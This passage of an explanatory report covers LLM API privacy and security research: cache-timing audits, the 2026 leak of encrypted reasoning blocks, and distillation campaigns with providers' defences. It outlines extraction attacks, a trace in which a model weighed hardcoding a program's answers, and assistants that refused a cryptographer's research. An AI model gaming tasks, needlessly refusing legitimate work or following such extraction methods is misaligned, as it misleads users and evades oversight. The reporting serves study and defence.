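where F₁(t) is the share of responses in the first set that began within time t, and F₀(t) is the same share for the second set. A large D means that responses tended to start sooner when a shared cache could have helped. The team reported a cache only if chance alone would produce such a large gap less than once in 100 million tests.

This gives the audit an advantage over tests of training data. An author who suspects that a model was trained on her novel cannot see how it would have behaved otherwise, but Gu's team could measure how the service behaved when a cache could not help. They could therefore control the rate of false accusations without knowing anything about the provider's system. A negative result is weaker evidence. The test found no difference in response times for DeepSeek's API, even though DeepSeek disclosed that the API used a cache.

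Gu and colleagues audited 17 providers in September and October 2024 and detected caching at eight. At seven of these, customers in different organisations shared a cache: Azure, Deep Infra, Fireworks, Lepton, OpenAI, Perplexity and Replicate. At OpenAI this applied only to an embedding model, which converts text into lists of numbers for uses such as search. OpenAI's chat model, like Anthropic's, shared a cache only within each customer's organisation, so the audit confirmed what both providers' documentation said.

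The team notified the providers in October 2024 and gave them 60 days before publication, though they ended up having longer. At least five made changes, such as separating organisations' caches or correcting their documentation. OpenAI stopped sharing the embedding model's cache between organisations before the paper appeared.

It is less clear how much another customer could have learned. Gu and colleagues could detect whether someone had sent a prompt with a known beginning, but they failed to recover an unknown prompt piece by piece. One wrong guess ruins the attempt, and each guess can be cached and distort later measurements. They thought prompts built from a known template, with blanks for personal details, might be easier to recover.

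### Resellers that pool their customers

Separating caches by organisation does not isolate users from each other when thousands of them reach a provider through the same organisation. In *CacheProbe*, Fahey (2026) tested OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks and found that all three kept direct customers' caches separate. But OpenRouter, a gateway that resells access to many models, sent its customers' requests under its own credentials, so the providers treated them all as one customer. One OpenRouter account could then benefit from prompts cached by another. On Groq this happened in every test that reported cache use, and on OpenAI in about 5%. The sharing stopped when customers supplied their own credentials.

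Fahey blames a gap in responsibility. The providers had done what they promised, and the gateway may not have known how their caches worked. OpenRouter acknowledged Fahey's report and asked to see the code, but did not respond after Fahey sent an invitation.

Sun, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *KeyPooling*, tested five open-source gateways and found that none gave customers separate credentials by default. On OpenRouter, they detected sharing between accounts for 12 of 28 models, which together carried about a third of the traffic they were studying. They relied mainly on the count of cached tokens that providers include with each response, which is less noisy than timing.

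Sun and colleagues also got further than Gu's team in recovering unknown text. On one commercial route, they reconstructed eight consecutive pieces of a sequence they had planted. The sequence contained only 16 bits of information, equivalent to picking one number out of 65,536, so the result is far from reading a stranger's messages. It does show that the attack can work under good conditions, and they warn that obstacles such as rate limits and unpredictable routing are not security measures.

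Gateways cannot always solve the problem by giving each customer a separate account with the provider. OpenAI separates caches by organisation, and Anthropic by workspace, with at most 100 workspaces per organisation. A gateway with more customers than that has to put some of them in the same workspace. Sun and colleagues propose that the gateway mark each customer's private text so that the text can match only that customer's earlier prompts, while all customers still share the cache for public instructions at the start of the prompt. They estimate this would raise costs by 1.7% to 2.5%.

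### Who benefits from the fixes

When OpenAI and Google restricted log probabilities in 2024, they protected their own secrets, but honest customers lost a useful feature. Padding and separate caches mainly benefit users. They also benefit the provider, which can offer a more private service without giving up any of its own secrets, and random padding adds little overhead. This may be why OpenAI fixed Whisper Leak within about two months.

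Not every provider followed, and those that did not face little market pressure to do so, because neither users nor providers can tell when someone has recorded the sizes of a user's messages. Cloudflare reported in 2024 that it had seen no malicious use of the token-length attack, but this was weak reassurance because an eavesdropper who only listens leaves no trace on the provider's systems.

The cache audit also revealed an unpublished detail about the architecture of text-embedding-3-small, OpenAI's embedding model. Gu and colleagues found that the model could reuse cached work when two texts began alike but ended differently. This is possible only if the model processes each token using only the tokens before it, as chatbots do. In the other common design for embedding models, the processing of every token depends on the whole text, so a new ending would make the cached work unusable.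 Assuming that the model is a transformer, the team could conclude that it has the same basic "decoder-only" design as a chatbot.

Giving each user a separate cache would not hide this, because a customer can run the comparison within a single account. A provider that wanted to hide it would have to stop caching or delay the fast responses until they looked like slow ones. With delays, the provider would still save computation, but customers would lose the extra speed. *Mirage* (2026) proposes a compromise that delays responses only when the pattern of requests looks like an attack. An audit of response times could easily look like an attack too, and an auditor whose responses were delayed would have to rely on the provider's own count of cached tokens.

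## The hidden reasoning traces of 2026

Message sizes and cache timings reveal only fragments of what a model has processed, but in the summer of 2026 researchers recovered long passages of reasoning that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had withheld from their customers. Some of these passages contained strangers' passwords. The passages also gave safety researchers a rare look at how commercial models reason.

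### Why providers hide the reasoning

A reasoning model writes out its working before it answers. Claude restates the question, tries approaches, abandons those that fail and checks intermediate results, according to Anthropic's *Thinking*, part of its developer documentation. Customers pay for every token of this reasoning trace, but no setting lets them read it. They get either a summary written by a different model or nothing. AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026) notes that the earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its reasoning in full, while the Claude 4 models return a summary and an encrypted copy.

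Anthropic's documentation says only that summaries prevent misuse. The misuse that providers discuss most is distillation. Traces show each step of a model's reasoning, so another model trained on them can imitate the method as well as the answer. OpenAI reports measured gains from such training, and in *Combatting adversarial distillation* (2026) it presents protecting exact traces as a matter of safety as well as business. Traces can also contain dangerous information that the model leaves out of its answer. Developers are reluctant to train this out of the reasoning, because training a model to keep its reasoning presentable may make it harder to monitor.

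Customers also want the traces. O'Shei (2026), writing as a developer in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, objects that users pay for these tokens and need them to follow what an autonomous agent is doing. He concedes that a model's reasoning is not completely reliable, but says it is often the first sign that an agent is going wrong, and that without it a bad process runs longer before anybody notices. Safety researchers want to read traces for much the same reason. Asking the model to explain itself is a poor substitute, and on several recent Claude models Anthropic may refuse attempts to get the internal reasoning into the answer.

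### An encrypted copy in the customer's hands

Providers often store nothing between requests, and some customers do not want them to, so each new request has to include the model's earlier reasoning along with the rest of the conversation. Providers therefore give customers that reasoning as an encrypted block, which their programs can send back but cannot read or change.

The cryptographer Matthew Green came across these blocks when he got an error message about a signature while setting up an AI agent. He spent a weekend testing them and published the results on May 29, 2026, as *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning*. He could not read or alter the blocks, but OpenAI and Anthropic both accepted unaltered blocks in other conversations, even from a different account. This suggested to him that each company protected all its users' reasoning with a single key. In one test, a number that a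 model had reasoned about in one session appeared in an answer on another account. He did not find a reliable way to make a model disclose reasoning it had been told not to reveal, and he warned readers to keep their expectations low.

Green also showed that the length of the hidden reasoning, as measured by token counts or response times, can reveal something about its content. Better encryption would not prevent this.

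The tools Green used treated him as a possible attacker. OpenAI's coding assistant stopped partway through and did not resume until he had uploaded pictures of his driver's licence. Later, both it and Anthropic's assistant refused to help him look for confidential information. He finished the work with Kimi 2.6, a Chinese model, which did not refuse.

Green reported his findings to OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI said it could not reproduce them, and by the time he sent his scripts it was too late. Anthropic said it saw no security implications but might warn developers in its documentation. Green thought Anthropic's decision was fine and took the two replies as permission to publish. He still advised both companies to stop blocks from working across sessions or accounts, although he couldn't say exactly what harm this would prevent.

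### From a warning to a demonstration

In early July 2026, Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues showed in *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* that an outsider could get Anthropic's, OpenAI's and Google's own systems to reveal the contents of hidden reasoning blocks. The attack worked because a block was not tied to the conversation, customer or model that had produced it.

The researchers had no original traces to compare with the recovered text, so they compared its length with the number of reasoning tokens the provider had billed. Luca Beurer-Kellner, one of the researchers, reports the results in a blog post for the security company Snyk, which has the same title as the paper, *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*. On 120 programming problems per model, the median ratio of recovered to billed length was 1.00 for all three providers, and between 82% and 89%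 of the traces came within 5% of the billed length. Text of the right length can still contain wrong words, and the researchers acknowledge that nobody outside the providers can verify every token. But some recovered text contained keys and names that appeared nowhere else in the session, which is hard to explain if the text was invented.

Before publishing, Panfilov and colleagues reported the attack to the providers, as well as to Microsoft and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Every provider acknowledged the report, and the team could no longer reproduce the attack afterward. Beurer-Kellner says the providers fixed it mainly by checking blocks more strictly, for example by making each block work only in its original conversation and with its original model. The paper was public by August 11, when Green added a note to his post crediting the team.

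The warning in May demonstrated no harm and led to one possible change in the documentation. Three companies made quick fixes two months later, after a demonstration with real passwords. Green himself agreed with Anthropic's decision in May, so it would be unfair to call the company careless. But his advice would have required relatively little of the companies, and at least the part about accounts would have prevented the privacy problem that the team found next.

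### What strangers' logs contained

Developers often publish complete logs of their sessions with AI agents so that others can study or repeat the work. They can search the visible text for passwords and delete them, but the encrypted blocks stay in the log unless they remove those too.

Panfilov and colleagues collected 6,708 such logs from GitHub and Hugging Face and decoded 315,320 blocks. An AI model flagged 8.6% of the blocks as possibly sensitive. A second pass removed placeholders, variable names and other false alarms, leaving 1,028 blocks, or 0.3%, with at least one sensitive item. These blocks came from 328 of the logs, or 4.9%.

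The paper breaks the items down by type. After removing duplicates, the totals are as follows.

| Type of item | All logs | Excluding benchmark runs | Found only in the hidden reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information | 367 | 204 | 13 |
| Credentials, such as passwords and API keys | 182 | 126 | 16 |
| Technical identifiers, such as file paths | 363 | 351 | 30 |
| Other | 29 | 23 | 5 |

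The total of 182 credentials includes those found in benchmark runs, in which agents often handle the details of invented people. The 4.9% figure appears to include benchmark runs too. The team found 126 credentials, including 62 API keys and 33 passwords, in genuine user sessions.

Most of the 704 items from genuine sessions were already exposed in the visible part of the log. Only 64 were missing from it, and only 16 of those were credentials. Anyone could have found the other 110 credentials by reading the log, without decoding anything. Panfilov and colleagues reply that this share is irrelevant, because all 62 API keys would still have been in the blocks even if every user had carefully cleaned the visible text. They also found that cleaning up could cause a leak. When a user asked an agent to remove private information from a session, the model often listed the information in its hidden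 reasoning first.

The counts could be too high or too low. The second AI model judged each item by its form, ignored any sign that a key had expired, and was instructed to count doubtful cases as real, which probably inflates the total. But the paper reports second-stage verdicts on only 6,950 of the 27,165 blocks flagged in the first stage, and public logs are probably less sensitive than companies' private logs. The figures also don't show how many of the keys still worked, since checking would have meant trying to log in with them.

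Beurer-Kellner advises users to treat anything a model reasoned about in a shared log as breached, and to remove the reasoning blocks before sharing more logs. For logs already in circulation, the paper recommends that providers retire the old encryption keys. This would make the blocks permanently unreadable but also prevent customers from resuming old sessions.

### Decoding strangers' data to prove a point

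The team showed that outsiders could read private reasoning by reading it themselves. The people who posted the logs had agreed to publish only the visible text, because they couldn't see the reasoning. Some of the information in the reasoning was about people who hadn't posted anything, such as the customers of a business whose records an agent was checking.

Panfilov and colleagues describe several safeguards. They worked in an isolated environment, left the sorting to AI models, and deleted the recovered secrets after classifying and counting them. They shared preliminary findings with the providers and with the platforms that hosted the logs, so that those companies could reduce the risk to users. The paper does not describe contacting the affected people directly.

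The team also proved that the leak existed in a less intrusive way, by decoding 156 benchmark runs in which two models handled a fictional person's information and recovering the name, address and other details. This could not harm any real person, but it did not show that real users had already published their secrets by accident. After the response to Green's report, the team had some reason to think that a purely theoretical risk would not be enough.

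This justifies decoding some real logs, but probably not all of them. A random sample of 1,000 sessions would have estimated the 4.9% rate to within about 1.3 percentage points and exposed about 15% as many people. The appendix is harder to defend because it prints excerpts from real sessions with keys, passwords and names only partly masked. The team must therefore have kept some of the text in some form, and readers can see more of it than was necessary to support the argument.

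### What the traces showed researchers

For a few weeks, outsiders could compare the hidden reasoning of commercial models with what the providers chose to show. Panfilov and colleagues did this for 33 traces from competition mathematics problems, 18 from Claude Opus 4.8 and 15 from GPT-5.6 Sol.

In nine of the 18 Opus traces, the model stated the answer before working it out, sometimes remarking that it knew the problem. This suggests that the problems or their solutions were in its training data. Such remarks appear only in the reasoning, and they are more useful than most membership tests for checking whether a model has seen an exam before.

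Some summaries were misleading. One Opus trace included a half-remembered value that the model questioned and then dropped, but the summary stated the value as a fact. A summary of a GPT-5.6 Sol trace contained no mathematics, only thoughts about how to format the answer. The paper reports a considerable number of unfaithful summaries, though in its own small sample, eight of the nine summaries that could have hidden an early answer reported it. Even so, summaries can omit the model's doubts, which matters to customers who use them to supervise agents.

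Other traces were barely readable. GPT models in particular wrote in a clipped, repetitive style, and one trace by GPT-5.5 begins "Need app.css truncated. Need maybe not need." Willison (2026), a software developer who wrote about the paper, thought such text was clearly never meant for people to read. The recovery method probably didn't garble the traces, since one illegible GPT-5 trace had exactly the billed length and other researchers had already reported similar oddities in OpenAI's models in 2025. Illegible reasoning makes it harder for anyone, including the provider, to catch misbehaviour by reading traces. Panfilov and colleagues think a reliable monitor would need training on each model's own vocabulary.

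They also searched the real sessions for the word "cheat". In one, a user asked GPT-5.2 to write a quantum program that finds the factors of 15. The model considered returning 3 and 5 whatever the simulation produced, then decided to make a genuine attempt and keep those numbers as a fallback. A keyword search cannot show how common this is. Outsiders rarely see this material, and the paper says that this is, to the authors' knowledge, the first fully independent report of such behaviour outside test settings.

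Beurer-Kellner also complains that safety research on commercial models proceeds largely without access to their reasoning. In one exception, in August 2026, two staff members of the evaluator METR and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, a safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its agents had hacked Hugging Face. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, say that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they note in the report. But they were there by agreement with the company, to study one incident.

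Panfilov and colleagues suggest that providers could eventually stop encrypting the reasoning of older models. A competitor would gain less from an outdated model's traces, and many more people could look for problems in them. They also recognise the risk that traces contain dangerous information even when the answers do not.

### Comparing Claude's reasoning with open models

The team also used the recovered traces to look for signs that recent open models had learned from closed ones. They gave each open model the first few words of a trace, let it continue, and measured whether the result resembled the source.

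Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, reacted most strongly. On 30 exam questions, the team gave it the first 1% of Claude Opus 4.8's reasoning and compared its visible answer with Claude's. The overlap in words and short phrases rose from 0.16 to 0.31 on science and mathematics questions and from 0.20 to 0.29 on others. Inkling, another open model, showed no significant change. The effect also did not appear when Kimi K3 received the opening of Inkling's reasoning instead of Claude's, so text from another model was not enough to cause it.

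A second experiment used a classifier to distinguish the open models' reasoning from the closed models'. Giving the open models four words of Claude's reasoning lowered the classifier's AUC from 0.99 to 0.94 for GLM-5.2 and to 0.97 for Kimi K3. These shifts are real but small, and even at 0.94 the classifier could nearly always distinguish GLM-5.2 from Claude. Both models also reasoned more briefly after a few of Claude's words. Words from an older Kimi model also shortened their reasoning, but by less.

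The team found no sign that any model had memorised the traces word for word. Of the models tested, Kimi K3 was the most likely to reproduce a 16-token stretch of Claude's reasoning, and it would have needed about ten billion attempts.

Panfilov and colleagues state prominently that this analysis cannot establish distillation. They ran it after the providers had fixed the flaw, so they could not collect more traces and had to rely on a small set drawn mostly from benchmarks. They also did not control how other companies ran the open models. Even a larger study would not rule out that Kimi K3 picked up Claude's habits from Claude's ordinary answers or from Claude-written text on the web, rather than from the hidden traces.

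### Preserved thinking

Anthropic has since gone further than the August fixes. According to its help page *Preserved thinking*, the API checks whether each block of reasoning comes back with the same messages, tools and standing instructions that produced it, and returns an error if a developer has changed any of them. Anthropic says that people engaged in illicit distillation commonly edit the earlier part of a conversation to make Claude print its reasoning, and that this technique is publicly documented.

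So far, the change applies to all API accounts on Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. On Claude Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, it applies only to accounts created on or after August 31, 2026, because Anthropic sees the most distillation-related abuse among new accounts. People who use Claude through Anthropic's own apps do not have to do anything.

Many developers edit conversations for honest reasons. They shorten older messages when a session gets long, insert reminders, or change which tools an agent can use. Anthropic offers replacements for some of these methods, several still in beta. Developers can also tell the API to discard the affected reasoning instead of returning an error, but the model then continues without it, and the developer may pay for many more tokens. Keeping the earlier text unchanged does lower costs, because the API can reuse cached prompts more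 often.

Preserved thinking also makes some audits harder. To test whether an applicant's name influenced an agent's decision, an auditor might change the name in an earlier message and let the agent continue. But the agent can then continue only without its earlier reasoning, and losing that reasoning may itself change the decision. Rerunning the whole conversation from the changed message is a better test, but it costs more.

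A second measure helps users directly. On Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, only the account that created a block, or an account linked to it, can have Claude read it. A stranger who downloads a published log therefore can't use Claude to read its blocks, a protection that the people in the August study lacked. Anthropic says the measure is meant to protect the privacy of shared or leaked logs and to stop distillers from moving harvested blocks to new accounts. Unusually, the same restriction protects both the provider's secrets and the users' data. Users still can't see what a block contains, so anyone who shares a log has to trust the restriction or delete the blocks.

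OpenAI has made a similar change. According to O'Shei, if someone edits an earlier message, its API automatically drops the reasoning that came after it.

### Did publication help the copiers?

On September 30, OpenAI announced that it had stopped a coordinated campaign to extract its models' hidden reasoning. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* dates the earliest activity it observed to the first week of July and says the operators did not break its encryption. The company linked part of the campaign to people associated with Moonshot AI, but Johnson (2026) noted in *OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI offered no hard evidence.

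The August paper cannot have prompted the campaign, which was already under way in early July. Green's post could more plausibly have prompted it, since it had been public for about five weeks. That was evidently enough time, because Panfilov and colleagues had read the post and had a working attack by early July. But the order of events does not show that the post caused the campaign. The operators may have found the weakness on their own, just as two teams independently found the leak of hidden sizes in 2024, and they may have started before OpenAI noticed them.

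## Large-scale copying of models and the restrictions that followed

The July campaign against OpenAI was part of a larger dispute. During 2026, American AI companies, and later the US government, accused Chinese developers of training their models on answers taken from Claude, GPT and Gemini. OpenAI calls this adversarial distillation. Providers responded by monitoring customers more closely and showing them less, and both changes affect auditors.

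### The accusations of February 2026

On February 12, OpenAI sent US lawmakers a memo accusing DeepSeek, the Chinese developer of the open model R1, of trying to "free-ride" on American models, according to The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026). Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns*, which argues for sanctions, quotes OpenAI's claim that DeepSeek employees wrote code to collect answers automatically and used third-party routers to get around OpenAI's restrictions. It also cites Google's threat researchers, who had documented a growing number of similar attempts against Gemini.

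Anthropic gave a more detailed account on February 23 in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), accusing three Chinese companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

| Company | Exchanges | Main targets | How Anthropic identified it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers | Request metadata led to specific researchers |
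| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Agents, coding, computer vision | Metadata matched senior employees' public profiles |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding agents, tool use | Metadata, infrastructure and the company's published product plans |

DeepSeek's campaign was the smallest, but it collected several kinds of training material. DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a scoring guide, and a developer can use such grades to train a model through reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. DeepSeek also asked Claude to explain the reasoning behind finished answers and to write inoffensive replies to questions about dissidents and party leaders. MiniMax was still collecting material when Anthropic noticed. After Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

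Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the companies bought access from proxy services. One proxy ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers. Across the three campaigns, the accounts averaged about 700 exchanges each, which a busy legitimate customer could easily exceed.

Anthropic said it was highly confident in these attributions and that other companies had seen the same actors on their platforms. It did not publish the records, so outsiders cannot check them, and its account includes no response from the three companies.

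### The US government's response

The White House took up the accusation on April 23. A memorandum from its Office of Science and Technology Policy, quoted by the Washington think tank CNAS (2026), describes "deliberate, industrial-scale" activity by foreign entities based mainly in China. By July, Trump administration officials were threatening sanctions, according to Semafor's *OpenAI's Brockman says distillation is a technical problem* (2026).

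In September, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to Anthropic's list in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns...* (2026). The agencies describe distillation as the core of the six companies' development strategy and consider it likely that the Chinese government knew about it. They also accuse Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on data from Claude Fable 5. This is consistent with how Panfilov and colleagues saw Kimi K3 react to Claude's reasoning, although their experiments could not establish distillation.

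Some of the advisory's details are hard to reconcile with the models' release dates. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek supposedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September, while R1 had been out since January. The agencies may mean later updates to R1 and V3, but the dates still would not fit. The list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI released for anyone to download and adapt. These problems make the lists poor evidence of which model was distilled from which, but they do not refute the main accusation.

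OpenAI's report of September 30 covered a single campaign. According to Johnson, OpenAI counted 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users on July 24 and 25, and had found 15,000 suspicious users by July 28, when it says it fully stopped the operation. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026), a Japanese news report, notes that the 16,000 prompts were attempts, not successes. OpenAI linked only a "core cluster" of the activity to Moonshot and was unsure whether the rest was connected. Johnson asked Moonshot for comment, but Johnson's article includes no reply.

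### How much the copying was worth

The number of exchanges does not show how much the Chinese models gained. Just Security, which argues for sanctions, concedes that the gain is hard to measure from outside and probably varies with the skill being copied and how well the company can use the data.

The advisory describes billions of tokens across millions of exchanges, which suggests roughly a thousand tokens per exchange. At that rate, the three campaigns of February would have produced about 16 billion tokens, including about 150 million for DeepSeek. By comparison, Banaei and colleagues used 50 billion tokens to rerun the late stage of training for a small model. A worked solution from Claude teaches a model far more than the same amount of ordinary web text, so these quantities could still matter substantially. But 150,000 exchanges with Claude seem unlikely to have been central to DeepSeek's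 progress, unless the company collected much more from other providers or without Anthropic noticing.

Anthropic's later figures are much larger. In *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, an article on the Chinese business news site Wallstreetcn, 许 reports that Anthropic turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic from distillers. The figures may be larger because the campaigns grew, or because Anthropic counted the questions as well as the answers. A total that includes questions grows quickly with AI agents, because they resend the whole conversation at every step.

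The three companies evidently thought the data was worth the effort, and MiniMax's quick move to the new model suggests it wanted the most recent answers. The advisory goes too far when it calls DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading for leaving out the cost of distilled data. Nobody has published an estimate of that cost, and 150 million tokens at ordinary commercial prices would cost only thousands of dollars.

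### What the campaigns owe to published research

Research on extraction probably contributed little to the campaigns that Anthropic described in February. Distillation is a standard technique, and Toner (2026), in testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee, cites a 2015 paper on it by Hinton, Vinyals and Dean. The companies running the campaigns mostly needed good answers to useful questions, and their main difficulty was getting enough accounts. The 2024 work on hidden sizes would not have helped with either.

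Public research helped show that reasoning traces were worth collecting. Google at first let users read Gemini's reasoning, and Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* notes that some prominent early research on reasoning models built on those traces. According to the newsletter, Google probably hid them for fear of distillation. Green's post in May may also have helped the operators of the July campaign. If OpenAI published the earliest requests it detected, they might show whether the operators were following a known method.

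Request counts do not cleanly separate commercial copying from research. The three companies sent Claude about 150 times as many requests as Tramèr and colleagues needed, on average, to copy a small neural network. But for the news publishers' lawsuit against OpenAI, their experts sent about 15 times the total in Anthropic's report. Panfilov and colleagues decoded about 20 times as many blocks of reasoning as the number of prompts OpenAI counted on the campaign's two busiest days.

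The distillers had thousands of accounts under false names, and the staff and computing power to turn the models' answers into a competing product. The academic teams usually worked through their own accounts or with the provider's agreement, and stopped once they had shown what was possible.

### How providers recognise a distiller

A request from a distiller can look harmless on its own. Anthropic gives the example of an instruction to analyse data carefully, which becomes suspicious only when variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. The company therefore uses what it calls behavioural fingerprinting to recognise customers by their habits. It looks for large numbers of requests on a few subjects, repetitive wording, and a focus on skills that are valuable in training. Links between accounts are further evidence; DeepSeek's accounts, for instance,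 shared payment methods and sent requests in identical patterns.

Providers then ban the linked accounts together. OpenAI removes between several thousand and tens of thousands of accounts a week, according to 日本時事新聞, and the number rose sharply over the summer. Anthropic has banned tens of thousands in total, some less than two hours after they began an attack. Because the proxies quickly replace banned accounts, providers also share technical indicators that help others recognise the same operation. OpenAI shared its September findings with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The forum's issue brief *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) distinguishes the practice from authorised distillation.

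Other defences work on individual requests. OpenAI trains its models to recognise and refuse attempts to extract their reasoning, while still answering ordinary requests for an explanation. One classifier checks what the customer sends, and another checks what the model sends back, including instructions to outside tools, where reasoning could leak without appearing in the answer. Both companies also tie hidden reasoning to its original conversation and prevent weaker or older models from reading the reasoning of newer ones.

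The government advisory recommends the more aggressive step of subtly altering answers when a provider suspects distillation. *DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) classifies such defences into rewording answers, poisoning them as training data, and revealing less information. When Jiang wrote in March, nobody had evaluated these defences systematically. The results Anthropic and OpenAI published that autumn mainly concern the effect of revealing less reasoning.

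### Training on full and summarised reasoning

Hiding the exact reasoning protects a provider only if a summary is much less useful to a copier. Anthropic and OpenAI both tested this by training student models, one on complete reasoning traces and another on summaries. 许 reports Anthropic's result, which used Claude Opus 4.8 as the teacher. 日本時事新聞 reports OpenAI's, which used a model of the same class as GPT-6 Astra.

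| Test | Trained on summaries | Trained on full traces |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 71.8% | 80.4% |
| OpenAI: ExploitBench (exploiting known software flaws) | 26.2% | 36.0% |
| OpenAI: SEC-bench Pro (cybersecurity) | 30.6% | 38.4% |
| OpenAI: ExploitBench, with much less room to reason | 18.0% | 13.6% |

In the first three rows, student models trained on full traces scored 8 to 10 percentage points higher than those trained on summaries. OpenAI had trained the students only on programming and defensive security, so it concluded that full traces can teach skills beyond the original tasks. When the students had to reason briefly, however, the one trained on summaries did better on ExploitBench, possibly because the other had learned to reason at length and reached the length limit before finishing.

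OpenAI gave both students a little reinforcement learning before the tests, and this often affected their scores more than the type of trace did. On SEC-bench Pro, it raised the score of the student trained on summaries from 1.5% to 30.6%, while the two students finished only 7.8 points apart. Hiding exact traces therefore slows a competent rival, but one that can do its own reinforcement learning could make up much of the difference. Anthropic's student scored 71.8% with summaries alone, but without its score before distillation, nobody can tell how much of that came from Claude.

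### What the new defences achieved

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that the new methods cut the data that distillers harvested by around 90 to 99 percent. The company's wording in Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), a Reuters story, shows that the figure covers reasoning tokens but not the ordinary answers that made up much of the earlier campaigns. Anthropic can also count only the extraction it detects on its own systems, so the reduction would look larger than it was if a distiller found a method that the classifiers miss.

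OpenAI measured its defences with simulated attacks by six AI models, which adapted their approach to the target's replies and had access only to what an outside customer could see. They extracted reasoning from earlier questions 54.0% of the time against the defences GPT-6 Astra had at its release in September, and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra in November. For reasoning about the current question, the rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%.

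If the 16,000 prompts from the two days in July had succeeded at the September rate, the operators would have obtained about 8,600 pieces of reasoning, compared with 32 at the November rate. But the test compares different models as well as different defences, so it cannot show how much each contributed to the drop. OpenAI has started applying some of the improvements to GPT-6 Astra, and testing that model again would separate the two effects.

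OpenAI had already fixed the flaw in its encrypted reasoning blocks by the time GPT-6 Astra came out, but its own attackers' starting success rate was still above 50%. The fix had evidently not protected the reasoning from other attacks. In September 2026, Javaheri and colleagues raised a more general doubt about defences that hide the exact reasoning but leave an approximate version recoverable.

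OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters in July that technology could solve the distillation problem. But Just Security argues that technical defences cannot deter companies that profit from copying and face almost no consequences. The autumn results support Brockman on hidden reasoning. Ordinary answers are harder to protect because providers have to show them to customers. Anthropic warns that if one company defends its models, distillers may just move to another with weaker protection.

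### The cost to honest customers

Large audits produce many of the request patterns that providers use to detect distillation. Auditors may ask the same question dozens of times to measure how the answers vary, or send thousands of nearly identical requests about one subject. They may open several accounts to test whether the provider treats the accounts differently, and they may ask the model to explain how it reached an answer. None of this proves bad intent, but a classifier works from the pattern of requests and has no information about what auditors do with the answers.

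Anthropic puts the false-positive rate of its new classifiers below 0.1%, so they should block fewer than one in 1,000 legitimate requests. That is low, but as in membership tests, false positives can still make up a large share of the results when the targets are rare. If one request in 1,000 came from a distiller and the classifiers caught them all, up to half of the blocked requests would still be legitimate. The mistakes are also unlikely to fall evenly, because a researcher who studies reasoning might trigger the classifiers often, while a customer who asks for recipes probably never will. OpenAI's document gives no false-positive rate.

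Since September 24, Anthropic has again charged for requests that its safeguards block, if the safeguard's false-positive rate is below 0.1%. The charge makes repeated attempts more expensive for distillers, but honest customers also pay when their requests are blocked by mistake. Refunding customers who appeal successfully would remove most of this unfairness and cost little if mistakes are as rare as Anthropic reports.

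Researchers can also find it harder to open an account. Anthropic tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and startups because fraudulent accounts were most often set up through these routes. Independent researchers may struggle to prove their identity, which a university laboratory can do fairly easily. OpenAI now requires companies to get approval before reselling direct access to its models. This should reduce the number of unreliable resellers, but scholars in countries without official access may lose their only way to study the models.

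How a provider treats suspicious requests matters as much as how often it misjudges them. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* criticises Anthropic for silently limiting help with AI development. It notes, however, that Claude Fable handles suspected distillation openly, by switching to an Opus model and notifying the user, so she at least knows that her results come from a different model. If a provider instead altered answers subtly, as the advisory proposes, an auditor mistaken for a distiller would collect false data and might publish it. An actual distiller might be better prepared, since the advisory also says that Chinese companies run sophisticated quality checks to detect such countermeasures.

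Behavioural fingerprinting also makes it harder to audit a provider without its knowledge. Anthropic used request metadata to trace accounts to individual DeepSeek researchers, and it could presumably identify an auditor who wanted to see how the service treats ordinary customers in the same way. If providers share indicators carelessly, a mistaken ban at one company could spread to others.

Toner told the Senate committee that AI companies have to balance preventing misuse against making their products easy to use. The companies have published more about preventing misuse than about ease of use. Publishing separate error rates for researchers would also help, because researchers are too few to have much effect on an average across all customers.

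### Safety and commercial interest

Providers argue that distillation is dangerous because it copies a model's abilities without its safeguards. A developer may have trained the original to refuse help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and added classifiers that block dangerous answers. A copier can train a student model on useful answers and leave out the refusals, and the copy does not include the classifiers. If the copier releases the model openly, anyone can download it and remove any remaining safeguards. Anthropic cites Zhipu, the company behind Z.AI, which it accuses of distilling the cyber capabilities of leading American models.

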